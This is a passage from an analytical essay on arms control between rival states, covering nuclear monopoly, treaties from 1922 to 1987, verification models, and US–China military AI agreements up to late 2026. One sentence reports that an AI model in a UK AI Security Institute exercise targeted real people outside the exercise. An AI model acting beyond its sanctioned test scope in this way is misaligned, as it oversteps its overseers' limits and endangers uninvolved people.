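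Rivalry with the Soviet Union probably influenced the timing. Truman put off the Potsdam conference with Stalin, partly to find out first whether the bomb worked, and the first test took place the day before the conference opened. Groves said in 1954 that he had considered Russia the enemy almost from the time he took charge. His statement is good evidence of what he thought, but it does not show that Truman would have spared Hiroshima if relations with Stalin had been better.

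Institutional momentum helps explain why officials did not reconsider when the news came from Strasbourg. The project cost about $2 billion. In March 1945 James Byrnes, one of Roosevelt's senior officials, warned the president that the project would face relentless investigation if it failed.

If Japan had surrendered with Germany in May 1945, the United States would not have bombed Hiroshima. It would probably have finished the bomb anyway, because it kept making bombs after Japan surrendered in August. Belfield thinks the scientists' mistake about Germany brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade, which is plausible but impossible to check.

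The case suggests that a state with a lead might not use it to slow down. It is weaker evidence about testing, because the bombs worked as their makers intended.

### The American monopoly, 1945–49

For the next four years the United States was at peace and the only country with nuclear weapons. Production was slow at first, mostly because scientists had left and the reactors had problems. According to figures the government released much later, the United States had nine bombs in 1946 and 13 in 1947. The stockpile then grew to 50 in 1948 and about 170 in 1949. Better designs made some of that growth possible, and the Soviet blockade of Berlin made it more urgent, even though the Soviet Union still had no bomb.

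The lead seems to have helped more with control. Congress gave the bombs to a civilian commission, so the armed forces had to ask for them before they could use them. In July 1948, during the Berlin blockade, the military asked to keep the bombs itself. Truman refused, saying he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop one. Civilian custody meant it would take longer to use the bombs, and a president who feared a surprise nuclear attack might not have accepted that delay.

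Truman transferred the first nine bombs to the Air Force in April 1951, after the Soviet Union had tested its own and the Korean War had begun. By the end of the decade the armed forces held most of the stockpile. This supports Aschenbrenner's idea that a leading state can take precautions that it gives up when a rival catches up. But the Korean War would have been a reason to transfer some of the bombs even if the Soviet Union had not had the bomb.

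The American nuclear monopoly offers less support for Aschenbrenner's plan to offer the loser a deal. His precedent is the nuclear non-proliferation regime, in which states received help with peaceful nuclear technology in return for not building bombs. That regime took shape in the 1950s and 1960s, when the Soviet Union already had the bomb, and it mainly restrained other countries. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, it offered to put atomic energy under an international agency but wanted to keep its bombs until the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the talks failed. Belfield blames both American lack of interest and Stalin's distrust.

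Stalin responded mainly by hurrying. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, he put his security chief, Lavrenty Beria, in charge of a crash programme to build an atomic bomb. In early 1949, workers at the Mayak plutonium plant removed radioactive fuel from a faulty reactor by hand, and many received dangerous doses. The plant also dumped waste into the Techa River, which villagers downstream used for drinking water. Soviet industry was often careless with lives, so the American lead was not the only cause of these harms. Still, they are close to what critics of a lead fear, which is that a frightened state will cut corners to catch up.

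The Soviet Union did not attack American nuclear plants, although Katzke and Futerman's reasoning might suggest it would. This is only mildly reassuring about China, because in the late 1940s the Soviet Union had almost no means of reaching the United States. It relied on spies instead, and on 29 August 1949 it tested a close copy of the American plutonium bomb.

American intelligence badly overestimated the US lead over the Soviet Union. A CIA report of 20 September 1949 still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb, three weeks after the Soviets had tested one. A president who had planned a three-year pause on that estimate would have begun it after the lead was already gone.

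### How much of a lead a state can spend

A lead in AI would be harder to measure than the nuclear one because a new AI model produces no airborne evidence like the fallout that an American aircraft picked up within days of the Soviet test.

Uncertainty about the size of a lead can greatly shorten the time a state can safely pause. Suppose a state's best estimate is that it is 12 months ahead, and it will accept no more than a 6% chance of being overtaken. If the errors in its estimates are normally distributed with a standard deviation of two months, it can pause for about nine months. If the standard deviation is six months, it can pause for only about three. Better intelligence about the rival would then give it more time for testing than several extra months of lead.

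Theft could end an AI lead much faster than it ended America's nuclear lead. Soviet spies supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, but the Soviet Union still needed four years to find uranium, build reactors and make plutonium. A state that stole an AI model could run it immediately if it had enough chips. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that security at American AI laboratories was so poor that China could easily infiltrate them.

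Limits on chips therefore protect a lead even after a theft, much as the shortage of uranium did. But they don't show how far behind the rival is. To use up most of its lead safely, the leader would need to see inside the rival's laboratories, and the only reliable way to do that may be the kind of inspection agreement that a lead was supposed to make unnecessary.

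## What past agreements between rivals changed

Rival states have signed weapons agreements for more than a century, and some of these agreements lasted through the worst years of the rivalry. They are the best evidence on whether an agreement can reduce dangerous deployment while the states remain rivals. The useful questions about each are what it restricted, whether the parties could check on each other, what they deployed afterwards, and what they would have deployed without it. The table covers the first two questions for five agreements.

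| Agreement | What it restricted | How each side could check |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Number and size of battleships | Spies and newspapers |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | All biological weapons | No inspections |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Defences against long-range missiles | Satellites |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | Dangerous behaviour by ships and aircraft | Crews on the spot |
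| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | All land-based missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km | Inspectors and satellites |

The hardest thing to know is what would have happened without an agreement, since states may agree to give up only what they had already abandoned. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, mocks the assumption that hostile states will limit capabilities "they deem critical to their political goals". It also complains that the United States tends to keep observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. On this view, treaties restrain only honest states, or only weapons that states had little interest in.

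### Why inspections are so hard to agree

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states sometimes can't reach an arms agreement because any monitoring that reveals enough to catch cheating would also make an attack tempting. States often say they can't sign because the other side would cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman find this explanation incomplete, since a state that wanted to prove its honesty could let inspectors in. But inspectors searching a base for banned missiles would also learn the base's layout and the condition of its permitted weapons, which would help an attacker.

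In their model, one state might arm in secret while another watches it. In each period, secret arming costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. If it hasn't succeeded yet, the other state detects the attempt with probability *τ*. Let *G* be what the cheat gains from having the weapon, and *S* the most that the other state can offer as a reward for compliance, which comes from the costs that both avoid by not having an arms race. Leaving out the small discount for waiting a period, the deal deters cheating when

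[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*.

The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it. A state that cheats loses the reward if the other state catches the attempt, or if the attempt succeeds, because everyone can then see the weapon. The right side is what that state expects to gain by cheating.

With the made-up values *λ* = 0.2, *S* = 10, *G* = 40 and *k* = 2, the chance of detection has to be at least 50%. Suppose satellites and spies provide a 30% chance, and inspections that raised it above 40% would reveal so much that the other state would rather attack than keep the deal. Then no agreement is possible, even though both states would be better off with one. If *G* falls to 30, a 25% chance is enough, so the states can make a deal without inspectors.

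Easing a rivalry could therefore make agreements easier to check, if it reduces what a state would gain by cheating. But it might also reduce *S*, the reward for complying, because there would be less of an arms race to avoid, and states would then have less reason to comply.

Coe and Vaynman also show that a deal would always be possible, however tempting cheating was, if inspections revealed any cheating and nothing else. With such perfect monitoring, the honest state would detect cheating immediately and respond just as it would have without a deal, so it would lose nothing by signing.

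Iraq is their starkest example. It had no weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it went on obstructing inspectors. The office that hid the weapons programmes also handled Saddam Hussein's personal security, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. Many American officials took the obstruction as proof that he was hiding weapons, which contributed to the 2003 invasion.

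Earlier scholars thought domestic politics was the main obstacle to arms control. Coe and Vaynman argue that hawks can block an agreement only because the monitoring that would satisfy them is too dangerous to accept. Vaynman's 2026 book, *Enemies in Agreement*, gives politics a larger role. According to the New Books Network, it argues that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can make an agreement possible.

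### Battleships and what replaced them

In 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were all building or planning battleships larger than any in service. Under the Washington Naval Treaty, they agreed with France and Italy to stop building battleships for ten years, with a few exceptions, and to scrap many existing ships. The treaty limited the American and British battle fleets to 525,000 tons each, the Japanese fleet to 315,000 tons, and any new battleship to 35,000 tons.

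None of the five powers had to admit inspectors. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty thought there could be "no real doubt as to the facts" about the number of ships or the size of their guns. Spies could miss a small excess in tonnage, but this did not seem to matter much.

The limits on battleships largely held until the mid-1930s, but the competition moved to cruisers, which are smaller and faster. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns but did not limit how many a navy could have, and the largest permitted cruiser soon became the standard. Japan laid down 12 heavy cruisers between 1922 and 1928. The five powers also built aircraft carriers, some on the hulls of cancelled battleships and battlecruisers, although the treaty limited total carrier tonnage.

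The London Naval Treaty of 1930 limited the number of heavy cruisers, so Japan designed the *Mogami* class, whose ships had 15 six-inch guns and therefore counted as light cruisers. After the treaties lapsed, the Japanese navy replaced these guns with eight-inch ones.

This shift also made some ships less safe. The London treaty did not count warships of 600 tons or less, so Japan built small torpedo boats and armed them like larger ships. In March 1934 one of them, the *Tomozuru*, capsized in a storm, killing about 100 of her crew. The Japanese navy then had to modify other top-heavy ships. The treaty gave designers a reason to put too much into a small hull, though they could have chosen a lighter armament.

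No similar limits on armies or air forces followed. France wanted inspections, because factories could switch from civilian to military aircraft and conscripts could quickly enlarge an army. Britain refused, partly because it was weaker than it looked. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried that inspectors would discover the "bareness of the cupboard" and that France would stop believing British promises to help defend it.

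Even without the Washington treaty, the navies would probably have built fewer battleships than they planned. Britain was deeply in debt after the First World War, the US Congress was reluctant to pay for a huge fleet, and Japan's armed forces were taking nearly half the national budget. But the treaty seems to have led to cuts that tight budgets alone would not have. The United States stopped work on the battleship USS *Washington* when it was about three-quarters complete, and the US Navy sank it as a target in 1924. A government cutting ships only to save money would more likely have finished that one and cancelled those it had barely started.

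Japan left the treaty system at the end of 1936 and began building the battleship *Yamato* the following year. At more than 60,000 tons, it was almost twice the old limit. The treaty had probably been limiting Japan's shipbuilding, although relations with the United States and Britain were also much worse by then.

### A ban on biological weapons

President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme in November 1969, more than two years before the Biological Weapons Convention. He was under pressure over the use of tear gas and defoliants in Vietnam, according to *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, and American officials had argued that biological weapons were not militarily useful. Britain, which had also given up biological weapons, proposed a treaty. Leitenberg (2014) recounts in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the British draft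 would have banned research and provided for on-site inspections, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions. The two countries signed the convention in April 1972.

A few months earlier, the Soviet leadership had approved a massive expansion of its own biological weapons programme. The programme grew to 40–50 facilities, some of which could have started making thousands of tons of agents within a year of being ordered to. By 1990 Soviet scientists had tested 13 agents as weapons, along with systems to deliver them.

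The convention therefore did little to change either superpower's behavior. The United States had already stopped its biological weapons program, and the Soviet Union expanded its own. The convention may even have made the West less watchful. Davis (1999) argues in *Nuclear blindness* that after 1972 Western governments moved their experts to other work, closed intelligence desks and cut budgets.

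In early April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million people. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues identified 66 people who died. They worked out where most of the victims had been in the daytime that week, and nearly all of these had been in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running south from the laboratory. The wind had blown along that line on 2 April, and livestock died of anthrax along it up to 50 kilometres away.

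The accident was a failure of basic maintenance. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* attributes it to a misunderstanding about a filter that workers had removed for cleaning. Some workers had already complained of clogged filters and neglected checks, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*.

Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The National Security Archive records that Matthew Meselson, who later led the study, was at first sceptical of the American claim that the laboratory was responsible. He could settle the matter only after the Soviet Union collapsed and his team could interview families in the city. Because the convention had no inspections, outsiders had argued for more than a decade about whether the Soviet Union was breaking it.

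The convention may also have made the accident worse by giving the Soviet Union more reason to hide it. Officers did not tell city officials about the leak, and the KGB later confiscated hospital records. Zilinskas (2016) says in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that the programme was even more secret than the nuclear one because international law was about to forbid it. But the Soviet Union also hid nuclear accidents that broke no treaty, including a huge explosion of radioactive waste at the Mayak plutonium plant in 1957. People in Sverdlovsk might have learned just as little without the convention.

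### Why Soviet leaders continued

The high-level records are still secret, so Zilinskas relies heavily on interviews with scientists who worked in the programme. In his account, the most influential advocate was Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who feared that Soviet biology was falling hopelessly behind. Ovchinnikov reportedly said that the Communist Party's Central Committee would give nothing for ten new medicines but would fully support one weapon. His ally was General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme and had to defend it against officers who thought nuclear weapons had made it unnecessary.

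Their best argument was rivalry with other states. The Soviet General Staff believed the United States was ahead in military power and wanted to match any new American technology. Several of the scientists also thought the weapons were intended for China, whose huge population worried planners.

Soviet officials did not trust Nixon's renunciation either. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister led a delegation to former American weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centres, and he complained of the visit's "superficiality". The KGB told scientists in the Soviet programme that American work was continuing. Zilinskas thinks the KGB's directors must have known this was false, so the Soviet distrust seems to have been partly sincere fear and partly a pretext.

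American intelligence had made the problem worse. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed false information to the Soviet Union, and even after November 1969 they used a double agent to suggest that the United States still had a secret programme. Leitenberg concluded from interviews that the deception did not affect the Soviet decision to violate the convention. He also found no mention of it in the Central Committee documents he had seen, but these date from 1986 to 1992, long after the decision.

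Leitenberg and Zilinskas's joint 2012 history gives the deception a larger role. According to the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), they suggested the deception might have led to a massive expansion of Soviet work on anthrax. According to the summary in the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, it may have reinforced a belief that Soviet officials already held. These accounts are consistent if the false reports influenced which weapons the Soviet Union made and how many, but not whether it kept the programme.

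The programme outlasted the rivalry. After the director of one of its institutes defected in 1989, American and British leaders and officials raised the programme with Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991, without success. The convention at least gave them legal grounds to complain. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed and promised to end it, but he left the officials who ran it in their jobs. Foreign aid helped convert the civilian laboratories to other work. But in 2016 three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders, so nobody abroad could be sure the work had stopped.

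Inspections might have caught the Soviet Union cheating, but it would probably have refused them. Biological weapons plants resemble drug factories, so inspectors would have needed access to many secret sites. Coe and Vaynman expect no workable agreement in that situation.

### Missile defences

The ABM Treaty limited systems for shooting down long-range missiles. If one state could strike first and then stop the other's few surviving missiles, the other would feel unsafe and build more. The treaty originally allowed each side two sites with 100 interceptors per site, and a 1974 amendment reduced this to one site. Satellites could watch for the large radars that such systems need. Coe and Vaynman argue that the treaty talks succeeded, after similar talks failed in 1964, because satellites had improved.

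The missile defense systems resembled poorly controlled AI in that crews would have had only minutes to use the nuclear-armed interceptors, and engineers could never test a whole system realistically. A 1963 treaty ruled out such tests by banning nuclear explosions in the atmosphere. The United States opened its only site, in North Dakota, in 1975 and shut it within months. The Soviet Union kept its system around Moscow.

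In 1983, US satellites also detected the most important violation, a large radar that the Soviet Union was building near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow it. Soviet leaders admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar.

But the ABM Treaty did not stop the competition in missiles. A companion agreement froze the number of missile launchers without limiting how many warheads each missile could carry, and both sides' warhead totals rose steeply during the 1970s. They cannot have been the only cause of this shift from launchers to warheads, because the United States had begun putting several warheads on each missile in 1970, before the agreements were signed.

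It is also doubtful that the United States would have built a large defence even without the treaty. In 1969, the Senate came within one vote of stopping the American system. After the United States left the treaty in 2002, it deployed only 44 interceptors against long-range missiles over the next 15 years. This was fewer than the 100 the treaty had allowed, although the treaty had not allowed them in those places or for that purpose. Cost and technical difficulty seem to have restrained the United States more than the treaty did. That may be changing, since President Trump ordered a much larger missile shield in January 2025.

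*The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) shows that the Nixon administration simultaneously pursued disarmament, stability and its own advantage in the ABM negotiations. A state can therefore sign a limit without wanting less competition. Nixon gave up little by trading away defences that Congress might not have funded, and in return he got limits on the growing Soviet missile force.

### Missiles that both sides destroyed

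The INF Treaty required the superpowers to destroy a whole class of weapons. Satellites alone could not check this because the missiles were small and their mobile launchers could move at night. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept the proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would have seen secret technology in American factories.

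Negotiators solved the problem by limiting what inspectors could see. The United States proposed a sensor at a missile factory that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders decided that their generals were objecting to inspections mostly to hide waste and incompetence. Some violations could still have escaped notice, but both sides thought the chance of detection was high enough.

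By June 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles under the treaty and the United States 846. Some of the American missiles in West Germany could have reached Soviet territory in about ten minutes, so removing them gave Soviet leaders more time to check an alarm before responding and reduced the danger of a hasty decision.

The INF Treaty had gaps too. The two states could keep the nuclear warheads from the missiles they destroyed, and the treaty did not cover missiles on ships and aircraft. China was not bound by the treaty and built a large force of the ground-launched missiles it banned. The United States accused Russia of breaking the treaty and withdrew in 2019. In 2024, Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile at Ukraine.

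Most of these missiles were only a few years old, and both superpowers had been deploying them until shortly before they signed, so the treaty almost certainly removed them sooner than they would otherwise have gone. It also let inspectors confirm that they had gone. The superpowers might still have given them up without a treaty. Gorbachev wanted to reduce military spending, and in 1991 the two sides made larger cuts in other nuclear weapons by parallel announcements. Relations were already improving in 1987, so the treaty was partly a result of easing rivalry.

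A War on the Rocks analysis of a wider range of cases finds that rivals can agree on arms control when relations are tense as well as when they are calm.

### Rules for ships that meet at sea

The Incidents at Sea Agreement did not require the United States or the Soviet Union to remove any weapons. In the 1960s their warships followed each other at dangerously close range, and in May 1967 the destroyer USS *Walker* collided with Soviet ships on two successive days. The historian David Winkler, cited by the U.S. Naval Institute, says incidents increased because the Soviet navy expanded after the Cuban missile crisis and the war in Vietnam brought the two fleets close together.

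The agreement banned simulated attacks, such as aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships, according to *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. In its first year, the navies added signals for captains to tell each other what they intended to do. Officers also met every year to discuss complaints and, according to the U.S. Naval Institute, kept the details private so that people could speak freely. Compliance was easy to check because the crew of a threatened ship could see the violation.

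Incidents "dropped off substantially" in the agreement's first decade, according to the Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016). Neither navy seems to have published a consistent yearly count, so the size of the fall is uncertain. The fall also began during a period of better relations, when captains might have become more careful even without the agreement.

The events of September 1983 are better evidence, because relations were then at one of their worst points. A Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, and Soviet ships were harassing the American and Japanese vessels searching for the wreckage. The United States protested through the agreement's procedure. Admiral Sylvester Foley, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet, recalled that the harassment stopped. This is only the American account, but it suggests that the agreement could restrain sailors even when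 relations between their governments were very poor.

The United States had insisted on leaving encounters between submarines out of the agreement. American and Russian submarines collided in February 1992 and again in March 1993, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. The two navies were still following each other's submarines at close range even though the rivalry had ended, and no rules covered the practice.

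The agreement has lasted but has not always prevented dangerous behaviour. In April 2016 a Russian jet passed within an estimated 30 feet of the destroyer USS *Donald Cook*, as Stars and Stripes' *Navy chief* (2016) reported. The US and Russian navies reaffirmed the agreement two months later and were still holding annual consultations in 2021.

The United States and China signed a similar agreement in 1998 that set up annual talks but no signals. Three years later, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near the island of Hainan, killing the Chinese pilot. The collision shows that regular meetings alone don't make pilots keep their distance, though signals between ships would not have prevented it either.

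### Sharing locks for nuclear weapons

Rivals can also reduce a danger by helping each other control the weapons they keep. A permissive action link is a lock that stops anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without the right code. In 1960, members of Congress visited Europe and found allied aircraft carrying American nuclear bombs, with very little to stop a pilot from taking off. American officials wanted such locks after that visit, and President Kennedy ordered them for the weapons in Europe in 1962.

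The United States also shared the basic designs of the early locks with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s, as Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) note in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*. Both countries wanted to prevent an unauthorised launch, and the locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how a warhead worked.

In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that a common interest in preventing accidents is not enough for rival states to share safety technology successfully, because the technology's complexity also matters. A state can pass on a simple idea in a speech or a short document. But a complex safety system depends on practical knowledge that engineers learn by working together, so sharing it requires long contact between experts, which may expose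 secrets about the weapons.

By the 1990s American locks had become much more complex, with parts deep inside the warhead. China asked for help with them, and the United States refused. After 2001 the United States gave Pakistan equipment and training to guard its nuclear weapons, but not the locks. Pakistani officials worried that an American lock might contain a hidden switch for disabling the weapon.

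Cooperation with Russia went further in the 1990s, when American and Russian laboratories worked together to protect nuclear materials. Their scientists already knew each other, partly from a joint 1988 experiment on measuring underground nuclear tests. This fits Ding's argument, but the United States also had much less to fear from Russia by then, so it is hard to tell how much the personal ties contributed.

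Locks make each weapon harder to misuse, but they don't reduce the number of weapons. The United States had more than 7,000 nuclear weapons in Europe by 1971, far more than when Kennedy ordered the locks. The locks may have made it easier to keep so many there by answering the strongest objection to the weapons. This would be an example of the risk compensation that some formal models predict. It is also unclear how much American help mattered in Moscow, because Soviet leaders insisted on central control and would probably have developed locks themselves.

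Bucknall and colleagues apply similar reasoning to AI. Some safety techniques, such as training a model on people's judgements of its answers, also make the model more useful, so a government may not want to share them with a rival. Bucknall and colleagues think research on how to verify agreements is a better subject for cooperation.

### Which agreements cost the parties something

One way to tell whether an agreement changed anything is whether the parties gave up something they were still funding. Under the battleship and INF treaties, states did so by scrapping half-built ships and nearly new missiles. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, neither superpower did so. The ABM Treaty is in between, because the Soviet Union and the United States each had a system under way, but the American one had little support in Congress.

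The agreements that rivals reached set limits that both sides could check by means they were willing to accept. They also covered large objects that took a long time to replace, so a state that discovered cheating would have had time to respond. The INF negotiators succeeded only after they narrowed the inspections, so a more intrusive treaty is not necessarily a better one.

The activities just outside an agreement's limits mattered almost as much. Cruisers could do part of a battleship's job, so much of the competition moved to cruisers once battleships were limited. American captains had no such substitute for aiming guns at Soviet destroyers, and they gave up little by not doing it. An agreement is therefore more likely to reduce danger if it covers the obvious substitutes or forbids something that neither side values much.

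That second option raises the sceptics' objection again, that states only agree to what they already meant to do. Such a promise can still be useful if the state might later change its mind. Nixon's successors could have reversed his decision on biological weapons with an order, but after 1975 they would have had to break a treaty or publicly withdraw from it. Soviet officials broke the treaty anyway, because they had good reason to think nobody would find out.

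## What agreements on military AI have changed so far

No agreement on military AI yet limits how many systems a state may field or gives anyone the right to inspect them. Since 2023, governments have agreed mostly on principles and further talks. The table shows the main results and whether the United States, China and Russia have accepted them.

| Agreement | What states promise | United States | China | Russia |
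|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political declaration, 2023 | To test military AI and be able to switch it off | Yes | No | No |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | No |
| REAIM declaration, February 2026 | Human responsibility for AI weapons, testing, training | No | No | No |
| US–China incident channel, September 2026 | To warn each other of serious AI incidents | Yes | Yes | Not a party |
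| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | Human involvement in major military operations | Yes | Not confirmed | Not a party |
| UN decision, November 2026 | To work on rules for autonomous weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### General principles

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023, and nearly 60 states had endorsed it by late 2024. These states promise "appropriate and rigorous testing" of military AI throughout its life, proper training for its users, and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. A state that kept these promises would field few poorly controlled systems. But the declaration has no legal force, and each state decides how much testing is appropriate. China and Russia haven't endorsed it, so it gives American officials no reason to think that either country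 is testing its systems for longer.

The United States and China have both stopped endorsing the statements produced by a separate series of summits, called REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain). Both endorsed a general call to action at The Hague in 2023. In Seoul in 2024, about 60 states, including the United States, endorsed a more detailed "Blueprint for Action", but China did not. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries at the third summit, held in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, signed a declaration of 20 principles. Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine signed, but the United States and China did not.

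The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict what they could do against adversaries. The Netherlands signed anyway, as did Ukraine, which was at war at the time. The principles were probably too loose to restrict either country much.

### Nuclear weapons

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the commitment. It covers the most dangerous use of AI, but neither side appears to have given anything up. The United States had adopted the same policy in 2022, and there is no public evidence that China planned to let a machine make the decision.

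The Lima wording also leaves out the systems leaders use to tell whether an attack has begun. If an AI system reported 200 incoming missiles and a president had ten minutes to respond, the president would still make the decision, but might base it on a software error. The Seoul blueprint was better on this point because it called for human control over actions "critical to informing" a nuclear decision as well as those that carry it out.

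The United States and China have both kept developing their nuclear forces in ways that the Lima statement allows. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in October 2024 that AI would help people make nuclear decisions but must never make them itself. In its 2025 report on the Chinese armed forces, the Pentagon described progress towards being able to launch missiles on warning of an attack, which would leave leaders only minutes to spot a false alarm.

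The statement may matter more later. If a future Chinese or American leader wanted to automate retaliation, as the Soviet Union partly did, the other government could point to a specific promise.

### A channel for AI incidents

The United States and China held their first AI dialogue of the current Trump administration in September 2026. They had planned it after a summit in May, as the Washington Examiner reported in *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Later that month, during Xi's visit to Washington, they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed this agreement and a plan to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

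The United States and China have not published a definition of an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which events would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes (2026), in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November*, reported that there was still no public word on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

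A definition would have to settle whether governments should report cases like Claude Mythos 5's conduct in the UK AI Security Institute's July exercise. The model targeted real people outside the exercise, but this happened in a test and caused no harm, so a government could reasonably report it or not.

The US and Chinese governments don't fully agree on what to call the technology. President Trump prefers to call all AI "super intelligence", or SI, including systems nowhere near superintelligence in the usual sense. According to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, the White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use the term. But a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said only that China respected the American wording, according to a state television report by 赵 (2026), *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问*. The difference could matter in an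 agreement whose terms each side had to interpret.

Chinese officials described the dialogue's purpose more broadly than the Americans did. PTI's *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026) reports that Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, said the leaders had agreed to work together to prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI. Stan quotes Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, as saying that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". This position appears to rule out an international inspectorate, which many proposals for verification require.

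A channel also helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A formal AI channel might work better, since officials would have agreed in advance to use it. But it would mainly limit damage after a system failed, and would not oblige either country to test systems longer before fielding them.

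### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The only detailed account of what they agreed about military AI comes from Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, who spoke on CNBC the next day. According to AsiaOne, he said they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", and later that no major operation should be "launched without a human being involved".

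The first statement covers every military decision that AI makes, while the others cover only major actions or operations, a difference that would matter to a commander. An operation may include thousands of strikes, and on the narrowest reading, a general's order to launch it would be enough human involvement for all of them. Being "involved" also requires less than having control. Yuval Abraham's sources described Israeli officers spending 20 seconds on each name from Lavender, and an officer who did that would still have been involved in every strike.

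On that narrow reading, the understanding requires less than existing American policy. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 calls for appropriate human judgment over the use of force, whether or not the operation is a major one. China had asked for weapons to stay under human control in its position paper of December 2021. Both governments could therefore accept the understanding without changing any system they had or planned, as sceptics of arms control would expect.

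China's official account is much vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The report presents this as something Xi called for and does not mention military operations. A longer report in Chinese by 杨 and 王 (2026), *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, has the same sentence on AI. It adds that Trump named superintelligence as an area for more cooperation, along with farm products and energy.

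Bessent may still be right, since governments often leave things out of their summaries of a meeting and Xi's general phrase would cover military AI. But after Lima both governments published the commitment on nuclear weapons, so China evidently can confirm such a promise when it wants to. As of early December, neither side had released a written text, a definition of a major operation or a way to check compliance. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, likewise found that neither had explained how the agreement would work.

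Bessent also said the understanding had "nothing to do with competition", meaning that the contest for AI supremacy would not affect it. The timing partly supports him, since the Commerce Department had moved to further restrict China's access to chips only three days before the meeting. If the understanding holds, it will be an example of rivals accepting a limit on military AI without easing their rivalry. But a limit that neither side minds would survive almost any amount of competition, so its survival alone would be weak evidence that rivals can accept a more demanding one.

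More detail could come soon. Xinhua reported that the two countries would draw up an action plan for their relationship, and Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The Straits Times reported that before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent expected the AI dialogue to cover how each country tests advanced models before release. Such an exchange could help make military AI more reliable even if the military promise stays vague, provided the armed forces use what the civilian testers learn.

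### The UN decision on autonomous weapons

Two days after the Shenzhen meeting, a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons, which it had discussed for 13 years. The conference was held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on arms such as mines and blinding lasers. The treaty's 128 parties could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban, as Ziegler (2026) reported in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*.

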